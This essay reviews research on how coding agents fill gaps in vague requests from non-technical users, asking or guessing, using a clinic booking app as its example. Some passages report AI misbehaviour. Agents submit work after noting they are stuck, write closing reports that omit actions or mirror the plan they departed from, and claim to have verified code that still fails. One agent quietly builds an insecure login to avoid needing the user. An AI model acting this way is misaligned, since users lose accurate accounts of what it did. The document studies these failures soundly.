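*How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026) reports results more favourable to detail. Its 72 participants used ChatGPT to write a short program. Half of them wrote one that suggests free meeting slots, which is close to the booking app. One group started prompting straight away. Another first filled in a light template with a goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria and assumptions, and made only 8.7 percent fewer errors on hidden tests. A third group also had to write down what must always hold, what must never happen, what to do in unusual cases and which option wins a tie, and made 47.2 percent fewer errors.

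The two studies are compatible. The longer template drew out conditions and prohibitions, which models are bad at inferring. The list stayed manageable because it covered only one small function. But all the participants had taken a course in requirements engineering and knew what an "invariant" was. A physiotherapist could answer the same questions in plain language, but somebody would probably have to ask them.

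### How concentrated the defaults are

For larger choices, such as which outside service handles payments, the best evidence comes from Amplifying, a company that sells benchmarks to software vendors. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Claude Code 2,430 open-ended prompts that named no product, such as "add user authentication" and "how do i deploy this?" They tested three Claude models in four starter projects. Another Claude process read each response and identified a main choice in 2,073 of them. Most of the remaining responses contained no clear pick, and in 136 of them the agent asked a question instead.

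In some categories, the agent nearly always chose the same tool. Stripe made up 91 percent of its picks for payments, and GitHub Actions made up 94 percent for automatically testing and releasing code. For hosting, the agent chose Vercel in every identifiable case for the two JavaScript web projects, and mostly Railway for the Python one. The existing project affected the choice more than the user's phrasing did. Rewording the question left the leading choice unchanged about three-quarters of the time, and three identical runs all produced the same choice in 73 percent of cases.

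The follow-up, Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* (July 2026), put the same questions to the newer model Claude Fable 5. GitHub Actions and Stripe were now the only picks in their categories. But the most common choice overall was to write the feature from scratch instead of using an outside product, at 21.4 percent of picks, compared with 11 to 14 percent for the three earlier models. In 13 of the 20 categories, the top pick depended on the type of project.

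One of these defaults is directly relevant to the physiotherapist. When asked to add sign-in to a project that ran entirely in the browser, Fable usually built its own login, which kept its data in browser storage on the visitor's device. This looks like any other login, but an account created on a phone does not exist on a laptop, and the records have no real protection because the check happens only in the frontend. In one such case, the agent picked the design it could finish without the user, explaining that the hosted alternative "needs an account and API keys only you can create".

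Fable often left a note about such shortcuts. For about a third of its home-made features, it named a specific product to replace them later, either in the code or in the closing summary. Amplifying advises developers to read these notes and to check home-made logins carefully. An app builder with its own sign-in service may avoid this problem.

Neither study can show whether a popular choice is a good one. Ong and Vikati acknowledge that a product may dominate because it is better or because it appears more often in the training data. They also found that defaults can change abruptly. In the JavaScript project that needed a database tool, an older Claude model picked Prisma 79 percent of the time, and a newer one never picked it.

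### Thirty choices at 95 percent

Suppose an app involves 30 choices that matter to the user, and the agent gets each one right 95 percent of the time. If the choices are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95 to the 30th power, or about 21 percent. On average, one or two will be wrong. Even at 99 percent accuracy per choice, the chance of getting all 30 right is only 74 percent.

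In practice, many choices follow from the same reading of the request, so they are not independent. If the agent assumes the clinic has one practitioner, it will design the calendar, notes and accounts for one, and all of them will need changing if there are three. If the 30 choices form three groups of ten, and each group is right or wrong as a whole, the chance that everything is right rises to 0.95 cubed, or 86 percent. The average number of wrong choices stays at 1.5, but the mistakes now come ten at a time. The tendency to copy existing code also groups mistakes together, because it repeats bad decisions as well as good ones.

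Asking the model again is not much of a safeguard either. Richter and Papadakis had each model write ten programs for every defective description. In 50 to 73 percent of the tasks, all ten programs behaved identically in the tests. In 23 to 55 percent, depending on the model and the kind of defect, all ten were wrong in the same way. A user who presses "regenerate" and gets the same app back therefore can't conclude that the app is right.

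The agent is also more likely to be right about some choices than others. A uniform 95 percent is too low for the colour of a button and probably too high for the clinic's cancellation policy, which the agent cannot know.

### When the default is the better choice

The calculation includes only choices that matter, and most choices do not matter. The six details that Zhu and colleagues studied had no effect on whether the program worked, so an agent that stopped to ask about them would waste the physiotherapist's time.

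On technical matters, the agent's default is often better than what the user would have specified. A user who knows nothing about password storage might ask for a table of clients' passwords, to help people who forget theirs. When Ong and Vikati asked Claude Code to add a login to a Python project, it used bcrypt, a method designed to make stolen passwords slow to crack, although the prompt had not mentioned security. An agent that chooses Stripe by default keeps a small clinic from inventing its own way to handle card numbers. These choices draw on the experience of many programmers, and overruling them at random would usually make the app worse.

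That kind of experience helps least with facts about a particular clinic, such as how long a visit lasts or who covers during holidays. A concrete example in the request can help a lot here. Richter and Papadakis found that vague wording lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by only five percentage points on a second set of exercises, where the descriptions included sample inputs and their correct results. The physiotherapist could write, "If Anna books 10:00 to 10:45, the next client can start at 11:00." That gives the agent the length of a visit and the gap after it, and writing it takes no knowledge of code.

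## When does an agent ask, and when does it guess?

The physiotherapist can write an example like that only for a gap they have already noticed. The agent has to notice any other gap and then either guess or ask the physiotherapist a clarifying question, and either can be the better decision.

### A rule for deciding whether to ask

The following rule is only an illustration of the trade-off, not a description of how any agent works. Asking pays when

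p × q × L > c

where *p* is the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, *q* is the chance that the user's answer corrects a wrong guess, *L* is the cost of the error, and *c* is the cost of the interruption.

Suppose the agent has to decide which time zone to use for appointment times. Its guess has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, and a wrong guess would take up 600 minutes in missed appointments, apologies and repairs. The physiotherapist would need 5 minutes to read and answer a question. The agent could ask, "If a client books while travelling abroad, should the page show the clinic's time or the time where the client is?" The physiotherapist would probably understand this, so let *q* be 0.8. The question would then save an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 600 = 24 minutes, more than the 5 it takes to answer, so the agent should ask it. The agent could instead ask, "Should timestamps render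 in the server locale or the client locale?" The gap and the stakes are the same, but if *q* is 0.1 for this wording, the question would save an average of only 3 minutes, less than the 5 it takes to answer.

Under the rule, an agent should ask when an error would be serious, even if it is nearly certain of its guess. With *L* at 600 and *q* at 0.8, asking is better whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above about 1 percent, so an agent that is 98 percent sure should still ask. A guess about the colour of a button may well be wrong half the time, but the error takes only two minutes to fix, so asking saves one minute at most on average.

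An agent has no reliable way to know these numbers. It can't see what a missed appointment costs the clinic, and if it is overconfident it will set *p* too low. It also has to notice that it is making a choice before it can weigh asking against guessing, and researchers have mostly tested whether agents notice.

### How often agents notice a gap

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an early test with coding agents, used 500 reports of problems in real open-source projects, all of which human reviewers had judged clear enough to act on. GPT-4o rewrote each report as a short summary that kept the terminology but dropped much of the detail, especially code samples and error messages. Agents then worked from the full report, from the summary alone, or from the summary with a simulated user they could question. The simulated user was a model that had the full report and answered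 only from it.

When the researchers required the models to ask questions, every model solved more of the vague issues, up to 74 percent more than from the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of the success rate it had with full reports, while the weaker Llama 3.1 70B reached 54 percent of its own.

Without an explicit instruction, however, the models almost never asked. In a second experiment, each agent received either a full report (a clear issue) or a summary (a vague one) and had to work out whether anything was missing. When the prompt said only that it could ask if something was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions on 44 percent of the vague issues, and Claude Haiku 3.5 asked none on 97 percent. Telling Sonnet 4 that questions were critical to success lowered that share to 18 percent, and it asked needlessly on only 3 percent of the clear issues. The same instruction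 had no effect on Qwen 3 Coder, which never asked. Llama asked about nearly everything, including 93 percent of the clear issues. The summaries left out more than real users' vague reports usually do, so the gaps should have been easy to spot.

*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) deleted one to three details from each of 419 programming exercises. The model could ask one question at a time or return finished code. The exercises required about 1.65 questions each on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29 and GPT-5 asked 0.70. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.22, but many of its questions were not about the deleted details. When an exercise lacked two details, even the best model asked about both only 8 percent of the time.

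Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked slightly fewer questions when it reasoned at length before replying, averaging 0.24. Fang and colleagues suggest that reasoning mainly strengthens whichever interpretation the model has already adopted.

The models were best at noticing missing units and rounding rules. They were much worse at noticing missing rules about how to break ties, what belongs in a collection, and whether events happen one at a time or together. A booking app depends heavily on rules of the second kind, such as which of two clients gets the last slot, who comes first on a waiting list, and whether someone who has cancelled every appointment still appears in the client list.

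Newer models do not necessarily do better on longer tasks. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks, half of them changes to large software projects and half database queries. Each task has three to five missing facts, ambiguous requests or contradictions. One task, for example, was to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of how short a stop had to be. The agents could question a simulated colleague. Four leading models solved 75 to 89 percent of the tasks in at least one of three attempts when given all the information, but 4 to 24 percent when they had to decide whether to ask for it.

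Part of that drop comes from the test's design. The researchers kept only tasks that agents could almost never pass without the missing facts, and a single unresolved gap was enough to fail. The result therefore shows how often agents overlook gaps they need to resolve. Ordinary requests would fail less often, because agents can often guess correctly there. In the software tasks, no model asked about more than 36 percent of the gaps.

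Many of these gaps also could not be found by reading the request alone. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 percent of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11 percent when it had only the written request. An agent that asks all its questions right after reading the physiotherapist's sentence would probably miss much of what it needs to know.

### Requests in everyday words

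These studies started from text written for programmers. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) tried to imitate other kinds of user by making three vague versions of each of 750 programming exercises. One version left out the goal, another necessary conditions, and the third replaced technical terms with everyday words, as a non-technical user might. In the third version, "Sort the list of dictionaries by the 'id' key" became "Organize the list of items based on the 'id'."

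GPT-4o solved 89 percent of the exercises when the descriptions were clear, but only 9 percent when it had to write code directly from the vague versions. It solved the fewest, 6.7 percent, when the descriptions used everyday wording.

A real user would probably see a smaller drop. Some versions with no goal were only requests for a function to "process" a list of numbers, which no programmer could complete correctly without asking. The everyday wording was also sometimes vaguer than ordinary speech. The instructions for writing it suggested replacing "prime number" with "special number", but someone who wanted prime numbers would most likely say so. Li and colleagues had two experts compare 50 of their requests with real ones and found them about equally natural, but the real ones came from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a physiotherapist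 writes.

The most common failure in a single reply was to write code based on an unstated assumption. When asked to "organize" a list, CodeLlama sorted it in ascending order without comment, whereas GPT-5 Coder asked whether "organize" meant sorting and, if so, in which direction. Other agents asked something like "Can you provide more details?", which is little help to a user who doesn't know which details are missing.

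### Why agents guess

Some agents guess because they don't notice a gap in what they know, while others notice it and go ahead anyway. Trinh and colleagues classified more than 3,600 failed attempts and found that the GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs, with little sign of doubt. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway in 45 percent of what the researchers classed as alignment failures.

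Training is a likely reason agents guess. Trinh and colleagues point out that current methods reward completed tasks and answers that people prefer, and do not penalise a model for confidently solving the wrong problem. Benchmarks have the same weakness, because an agent that guesses a missing requirement correctly scores the same as one that asked. The incentive to guess is even stronger in training exercises where nobody is available to answer, because a question earns nothing, while a guess with a 60 percent chance of being right earns the reward 60 percent of the time. A model trained on many such exercises would learn to guess even when it had good reason for doubt.

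The best evidence for this explanation comes from changing the reward. Trinh and colleagues retrained a mid-sized model, Qwen3 32B, which earned 0.3 points for each question that found a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of each task, it earned a further reward based on the share of gaps it had found. The retrained model asked better questions and completed more of the tasks it had not seen in training. A version trained only on database queries also improved on software projects, which suggests it had learned something general about when to ask. *SpeakRL* (2025) reports a similar result with conversational agents, which completed more tasks after training that rewarded only the quality of their questions.

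These experiments show that training can change the habit of guessing, but they do not show that rewards for finished tasks created it. A stronger prompt alone made Claude Sonnet 4 ask about many gaps it had previously passed over.

### Asking a client before building

Most of the tests above used small exercises or changes to existing projects, but the physiotherapist wants new software. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) came closer to that situation. The team, which includes staff of the freelancing site Upwork, based 100 tasks on real Upwork jobs that had each paid at least $4,000 in total.

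Each task begins with an incomplete request and a folder of files. The coding agent can inspect the files and ask a simulated client any number of questions, but it cannot ask any more once it starts building. The simulated client is a model that has the complete requirements, and a second model checks each reply before the agent receives it. The agent passes the task only if its software passes every acceptance test. These tests run the software and compare the result with what the client wanted. In a separate run, the agent answers questions about the requirements, 512 across all the tasks, so that the researchers can compare what it understood with what it built.

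| Model | Tasks passed | Score on questions about the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% |

With only 100 tasks, the ranking of the top few models is uncertain. GPT-6 Astra's 67 percent has a margin of error of about nine points either way.

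Passing a whole task is much harder than meeting a single requirement. Each task had about five requirements, and Astra met 88.5 percent of them overall. If its failures were independent, it would have passed about 54 percent of the tasks. It passed more than that, which suggests that the failures were concentrated in fewer tasks, as would happen if a single misunderstanding can spoil several parts of an app.

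To measure what the questions contributed, Li and colleagues ran two of the cheaper models under three conditions.

| Model | No contact with the client | After asking the client | Complete requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed 62 percent of the gap between having no contact with the client and having complete requirements for Luna, and 52 percent for Flash. Much of the remaining gap probably exists because the agents stopped asking too soon. When the nine models ended their conversations, the client had fully explained only 34 to 54 percent of the requirements missing from the original request, on average. The agents also misunderstood some of what they heard, answering incorrectly on 3 to 6 percent of the requirements that the client had fully explained. More questions would not have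 prevented every failure, because Luna and Flash each failed at least a quarter of the tasks even with complete requirements.

The 6 percent reflects more than wrong guesses. The acceptance tests operate the software in a fixed way, so they require particular commands, inputs and outputs. An agent that never spoke to the client could build a booking system that any clinic would accept and still fail because a field's name differed from the one in the test. Some of the gain from asking therefore comes from details that the tests require but a physiotherapist would not care about and could not supply. The study does not separate these details from requirements the client cared about.

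The setting also favoured asking. The instructions told the agents to clarify important details, including how the client would run the software. The simulated client knew every requirement and was always available. A separate model checked the client's replies and sent back 561 of 4,418, slightly more than half of which contained an error. A real client has no such checker and may not yet know what they want. In the original Upwork conversations, about three in ten of the requirements missing from the first request came up only after the first quarter of the conversation.

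When Li and colleagues let agents ask questions throughout the job, Luna's pass rate fell from 49 to 26 percent and Flash's from 39 to 13 percent. They suggest that the agents confused new answers with assumptions they had already built into the code. This is consistent with the finding that many gaps appear only on exploration, because these agents could inspect the files before they asked. Together, the findings favour inspecting the files first, then asking, then building, though the comparison covered only two models.

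### Choosing questions that change the program

A model can generate many questions about a booking app, and most are not worth the physiotherapist's time. *ClarifyGPT* (2023) offered an early method for detecting ambiguity and choosing what to ask. The model writes several programs from the same description, and the system runs them on the same inputs. If the outputs differ, the description may be ambiguous, and the model generates a question about the difference. Its developers first tested the method with GPT-4 and ten human participants, then used simulated answers for larger experiments. The method's weakness is that a bug in one program can also make the outputs differ.

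Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, start from the questions instead. The method works in four steps:

1. The model lists as many questions as it can and writes two plausible answers to each.
2. It discards questions that have no bearing on what the program must do, and questions that the request already answers.
3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second. The system runs all six on the same inputs, at least seven of them. It keeps the question only if the two groups give different results on at least one input, counting a group's result only when at least two of its three programs agree.
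4. The model asks the most useful question left, reads the answer, and checks which of the others still need asking. It stops after five at most.

For the physiotherapist's app, one candidate question might be "Can clients cancel on the day of the appointment?" If a client tries to cancel a 15:00 visit at 9:00 that day, the programs written for "yes" would accept the cancellation and those written for "no" would refuse it, so the system would keep the question. The answer to a question about how to arrange the list of bookings in memory would probably not change the programs' results, so the system would drop it.

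Fang and colleagues tested the method on the ClarifyCodeBench exercises with four models. The averages were:

| Method | Share of missing details it asked about | Share of its questions that hit a missing detail |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to ask if something is unclear | 19% | 42% |
| ClarifyGPT | 28% | 17% |
| CONTRA | 38% | 45% |

CONTRA found more of the gaps and wasted fewer questions, but it improved the finished programs only slightly, possibly because the models often guessed the missing detail correctly, so asking changed nothing. With GPT-5.5, 64.6 percent of the programs passed their tests with CONTRA, compared with 62.5 percent when the model was only told to ask. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 57.3 and 56.1 percent.

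CONTRA applies only part of the rule. It checks that a wrong guess would change the program's behaviour, but not how serious that change would be or whether the user can answer the question. It might well drop the question of which country the notes are stored in, because the app would return the same notes wherever they were stored.

*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) studies that last problem, which corresponds to *q*. The researchers removed information from 500 software problem reports and counted a question as answerable if the original report contained the answer. Answerable questions tended to be about things a user could observe, such as the web address shown in an error message, while unanswerable ones were often about the program's internal state. They then trained a small model to ask questions that were both useful and answerable. An agent helped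 by this model solved about as many problems as one helped by GPT-5, with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. The study simulated users who write software problem reports, so questions they can answer may still be too technical for a physiotherapist.

### Questions and plans in current products

Coding agents can already ask users questions. According to Trinh and colleagues, Claude Code has a dedicated tool for questions, and Codex and Cursor offer interactive modes. However, agents rarely use these features at the right moment.

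An Anthropic study of real use gives a more favourable picture. Claude Code pauses to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Cosmic, a software company, gives the study's figures for the most complex goals: Claude asked for clarification in 16.4 percent of turns, and people interrupted in 7.1 percent. These rates don't measure how many gaps in the instructions Claude didn't ask about.

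Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* reports that agents offered a choice between approaches in 35 percent of their pauses, sought diagnostic information in 21 percent, and sought to clarify a vague request in only 13 percent. A programmer can readily choose between two approaches, but a physiotherapist asked to choose between two kinds of database has little to go on and may accept the agent's recommendation.

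Fang and colleagues also measured how well Claude Code finds gaps, using a small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, in place of Anthropic's own. Claude Code asked about 6 percent of the details missing from the ClarifyCodeBench exercises. OpenHands, an open-source alternative, asked about 8 percent, and CONTRA about 21 percent with the same model. OpenHands also asked questions about nearly a third of the exercises that had nothing missing, compared with 5 percent for the other two. Claude Code would probably do better with a stronger model, but the comparison shows that giving an agent a way to ask doesn't ensure that it asks about what is missing.

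Some products present a plan before they build. Claude Code has a plan mode, in which the agent reads the project, proposes what it will do, and waits for approval before changing any files. Lovable, as Shin and colleagues observed, shows several lines of planning before it starts. A plan can show the user many assumptions in one interruption. If the physiotherapist takes five minutes to read a page with ten decisions on it, answering ten separate questions at five minutes each would take fifty. But a plan includes only the choices the agent noticed, and the user has to spot a wrong one without being asked about it. A user can easily miss the assumption in "Clients can cancel at any time" but would have to consider it to answer "How late can a client cancel?"

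An agent can also report its choices afterwards. Fang and colleagues turned CONTRA into an add-on for Claude Code that reviews each finished change and lists what the request left open, what the agent did, and what it could have done instead. In a test on 40 small changes to open-source projects, 116 of the 262 decisions the add-on listed were missing from the agent's own account of its work. Only 3 percent of the decisions in Claude Code's final messages came with all three pieces of information when the add-on was off, compared with 46 percent when it was on. The add-on is aimed at developers, and one of its sample entries is about which compression formats a program advertises to a server. A non-technical user would need the same list to describe what the app does for their clients.

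### The case against frequent questions

Asking about 30 important choices in an app, at five minutes per question, would take two and a half hours. People use coding agents partly to avoid that kind of work. Trinh and colleagues therefore score agents on both how many gaps they find and how many of their questions are useful. An agent that needs 50 questions to find four out of five gaps scores 14.5 out of 100.

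Asking more questions also doesn't reliably produce better software. Vijayvargiya and colleagues' *Asking What Matters* found that success often levelled off or fell as the number of questions rose, because the extra answers brought irrelevant material into the agent's context. In their earlier Ambig-SWE experiments, Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six questions per issue and Claude Sonnet 4 roughly four, but the two gained similar amounts of information. Sonnet first looked for answers in the code, while Qwen often asked about things it could have found there.

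Grouping questions can reduce the burden on the user. Li, Wu and Chang observed that GPT-5 Coder tended to put related questions into one message, while Qwen2.5-Coder asked one, waited for the reply, and only then identified what else it needed. The physiotherapist would find a short list of questions before the build easier to deal with than a series of interruptions between clients.

A more serious objection is that an answer can make the app worse. The rule above counts only the benefit of correcting a wrong guess. Let *r* be the chance that the user's answer replaces a correct guess with a wrong instruction. The value of a question, before subtracting the interruption, is then

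p × q × L − (1 − p) × r × L

In the clock example, the agent's guess is right 95 percent of the time, so there are many more correct guesses to spoil than wrong ones to fix. The jargon version of the question was worth 3 minutes. If the chance *r* that it misleads the physiotherapist into overruling a correct guess is even 1 percent, the expected harm is 0.95 × 0.01 × 600 = 5.7 minutes, and the question does more harm than good even if answering it takes no time. The plain version was worth 24 minutes, so it still saves time after a five-minute interruption as long as *r* stays below about 3 percent.

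This danger is greatest where the agent's default is better than the user's judgment, as with password storage. The benchmarks barely measure this risk, because their simulated users have the correct requirements and answer from them. The safest questions for the agent to ask are about facts that only the physiotherapist knows.

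## Why do users not notice the assumptions?

When an agent guesses instead of asking, four obstacles make it hard for the user to catch a wrong guess in the finished app. All four could arise with the physiotherapist's booking app.

| Obstacle | Example in the booking app | What it would take to notice |
|---|---|---|
| The choice does not show on the screens the user visits | Two clients can book the same slot if they press the button at the same moment | Creating that situation, with a second person and good timing |
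| The choice shows only in the code | The app scrambles passwords with an outdated method | Reading the code, or asking someone who can |
| The agent reports the choice in words the user does not understand | "Timestamps persisted in UTC" | A translation into what a client would see |
| The user never thought of the question | Deleting a client also erases notes that the clinic has to keep | A person, a checklist or an accident that raises the question |

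A user can miss a single assumption for several of these reasons. If the agent rewrote its note about time zones as "the app shows every time by the server's clock", the physiotherapist would understand the note but might still not think of a client who books from abroad.

### A working preview gives little reason to look further

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested how well people understand a website that an agent has largely written for them. They asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Half used a coding agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, that edited their files directly. The other half used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Everyone then answered 12 questions about their own code, mostly from memory.

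The agent users finished the game faster and more accurately than the chatbot users, but they understood their code less. The gap in comprehension was more than 0.80 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), which researchers conventionally call large. Among chatbot users, those who knew more about web programming built better games. Nearly all the agent users built good games, so this knowledge made no clear difference to their results, but those who had more of it still tended to understand their code better.

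| Question about the student's own code | Agent users correct | Chatbot users correct |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen to the website if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

All of these students could program. A physiotherapist would do badly on the first three questions with or without an agent, but that would not matter, because running a clinic does not require recognising one's own code. The last question is closer to what a non-technical user needs because it concerns how the website behaves, and the agent users did no worse on it. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people can follow what a site does without following its code. The second explanation would be good news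 for non-technical users, but the game was an easy test of it. The students had all the rules in advance and could see the whole game on one page, whereas a booking app also has a database and other people's accounts, which its user cannot see on the page.

The students' reasons for not looking at the code probably apply more widely. Some wrote that they felt no desire to review the agent's changes because they could preview the website. One rarely reviewed anything, despite expecting this to be harmful "in the long run". These students could have understood the changes. A non-technical user has the same reassuring preview and learns much less from reading the code.

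The students knew that they understood less, since their ratings of their own understanding tracked their scores, but they still preferred the agent. People can know that they don't understand the code without knowing which of its choices is wrong.

### Awareness of risk and the ability to act on it

*From Prompting to Verification*, the survey of 162 vibe coders, found a similar gap between awareness and action. It compared 54 non-developers, who had no formal training or professional experience in programming, with 54 novice programmers and 54 professionals. The three groups saw the risks similarly. For example, they tended to agree that AI-generated code sometimes looks correct but misbehaves when it runs.

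Respondents rated the statement "Sometimes I give up on debugging because I can't understand the AI's code" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The median answer was 4 for non-developers, 3 for novices and 2 for professionals. Non-developers were also more likely than professionals to prompt again instead of investigating an error. About 45 percent of professionals said they always check the code before using it, and the only respondents who said they never do were non-developers.

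These differences between groups disappeared once the researchers controlled for how many hours a week people vibe coded, how long they had been doing it, and how much they coded without AI. More coding without AI went with more frequent checking and less reprompting, which suggests that practice matters more than job title. However, the groups differ greatly in how much they code without AI. Among non-developers, 46 percent never did it, while about half of the professionals did it for at least 11 hours a week. Controlling for that practice therefore removes much of what makes someone a non-developer. None of the factors significantly predicted giving up on incomprehensible code in the combined analysis, so the survey does not explain that difference.

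The answers are also self-reported, and people may describe themselves as more careful than they are. The experience groups were somewhat unstable too, since 25 of the 96 respondents the researchers could match to a screening survey from four weeks earlier had put themselves in a different group. Three-quarters of all respondents used ChatGPT, while under 6 percent of non-developers used Claude and about 2 percent used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Many non-developers were therefore probably getting code in a chat window, where they could see it, while someone using an app builder may never see the code.

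Respondents answered general questions about risk, such as whether AI-generated code tends to be fragile, rather than specific ones, such as whether an app might let one client read another's notes. A person can believe that the code may hide problems and still have no idea where to look for them.

Users who can't read code can ask the AI about it. *Good Vibrations?* (2025), an interview study, describes vibe coders asking the AI questions where programmers would traditionally read the code. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of 101 blogs, forum posts and similar sources, found that people often leave quality checks to the AI, skip testing, or trust the code uncritically. Asking can work well for choices that show only in the code. The physiotherapist needs no training to type "Who can read my notes?" But they have to think of the question first, and they still have to rely on the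 agent's account of the code.

### What agents report about their own work

Agents leave most of their actions out of their final reports. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with logs of their actions in 5,851 real sessions by developers, and found that a message mentioned about one action in eleven. Much of this omission is welcome, because most users don't want to read about every file the agent opened. The study also counted actions rather than choices, so the test of the Claude Code add-on described earlier is more direct evidence that agents leave out choices too.

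Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan. This would be a particular problem for a user who has approved the plan and has no other record to check the report against. The study compared only broad types of action, such as reading files or running commands, so it does not show that agents claimed to have built features they had dropped. The researchers also tried to measure false claims, but the model they used as a judge accepted far more claims than a human reader did, and they drew no conclusions from its judgments.

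Agents' reports on their own work can also be too reassuring. In *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026), a non-developer and a developer repaired an app that Google's AI Studio had generated. The non-developer did about 80 percent of the work. At each step the tool reported that it had verified its code, but the pair kept finding errors. This is a single app, but software practitioners seem to have learned similar caution. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 62.6 percent of them expressed doubt about actions that agents reported taking.

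Newcomers have less basis for such doubts. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people use two general-purpose agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus, to plan a holiday, make slides or decide how to spend $2,000. Most participants used chatbots often, but none had used an agent before. Fourteen ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many users did not realise anything had gone wrong. Others blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves.

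Manus produced a detailed log, but users struggled to pick out the important steps because routine ones looked the same. The agents also presented imperfect drafts as final. Participants still liked them, and average usability scores ranged from 70 to 91 out of 100, depending on the agent and the task. Neither product is a coding agent, and both have probably changed since the study. However, the participants resemble non-technical users more closely than the developers in most research on coding agents do.

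Participants did notice some wrong assumptions. One asked for a presentation about bats, received photographs with hardly any text, and concluded that the agent had taken them for an expert. They could notice this because the mistake was visible on the slides and they knew what they would need to give a talk. The physiotherapist could catch back-to-back appointments in the same way, but nothing on the screen would show that the app stored its notes in the wrong country.

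Plainer reports may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that shows the requirements of a web-browsing agent's task and the agent's assumptions. The study's 12 participants found errors faster with this interface, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident with it that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

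An earlier study by the same team included a simpler case. A participant asked the agent to put a pizza in an online shopping cart and believed the log when it said the agent had added three items, but the cart contained two. The log had no jargon to misunderstand, and the participant only had to open the cart to see the error. These are small studies of web tasks, so they don't rule out better designs for software. They suggest that a clear list of assumptions can make people feel they have checked something when they have only read it.

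### Noticing what is missing

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, gave people unusually good conditions for finding mistakes. Ten people in marketing, sales or business development, none with professional experience in programming or data science, read plain-language accounts of how the model Llama 3.1 70B had written code to analyse 27 weeks of sales data for a fictional television company. The researchers checked every account against the code and made the accounts accessible to lay readers.

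Each of the eight tasks came with a highlighted warning that the AI often makes mistakes and that some are hard to notice. Participants had to restate the method in their own words and then list its shortcomings. They each earned $8, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus.

The participants found many valid flaws, including technical ones, but caught none consistently. All ten missed flaws that could have led to a bad business decision. In one task, the AI had to find the settings that would maximise sales. It never considered going beyond past levels, for example by spending more on advertising than the company ever had, and no participant objected. In another task, the AI did not account for holidays when explaining sudden peaks in sales. Most participants missed this, even though seasonal demand is basic marketing knowledge.

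They were better at spotting a faulty step in the account than at noticing a missing one. This matters because many silent assumptions are omissions. For example, if a summary of the booking app never mentions holidays, it gives the physiotherapist no wrong sentence to catch.

In a second survey, with 18 new participants, Virk and Liu divided each account into clearly marked steps and, for half of the tasks, added two alternatives to each of the AI's decisions. One task asked for the best price between $800 and $1,200, and the AI had tested only $1,000. Five of the original ten participants had noticed this. Eight of nine noticed it when the steps were marked, but only four of nine did when alternatives were also shown. The alternatives were often technical and may have distracted people from a simple flaw. In four other tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, though not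 the ones the alternatives pointed to. With groups of nine, these results are only suggestive.

The model is old, but the experiment tested people's ability to notice mistakes, which does not improve when the model does. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, and those that remained might be harder to spot. A more important limitation is that the participants could only read, whereas the owner of an app can try it out. Several participants wanted graphs or concrete results, which they found easier to judge than a description of a method. The study also had no comparison group of data analysts, so it does not show how much training would have helped. On the other hand, these participants knew there were mistakes to find and had money at stake, while the physiotherapist only gets a message that the app is ready.

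A participant in the study by Shome and colleagues described the problem: "it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it". People need an expectation before they can notice a departure from it. *FlowCheck* (2026) found 23 failures in vibe-coded apps by comparing the apps with expectations written down before any code was generated. Someone who starts from a one-sentence request has few such expectations ready, and may discover the rest only when the app violates them.

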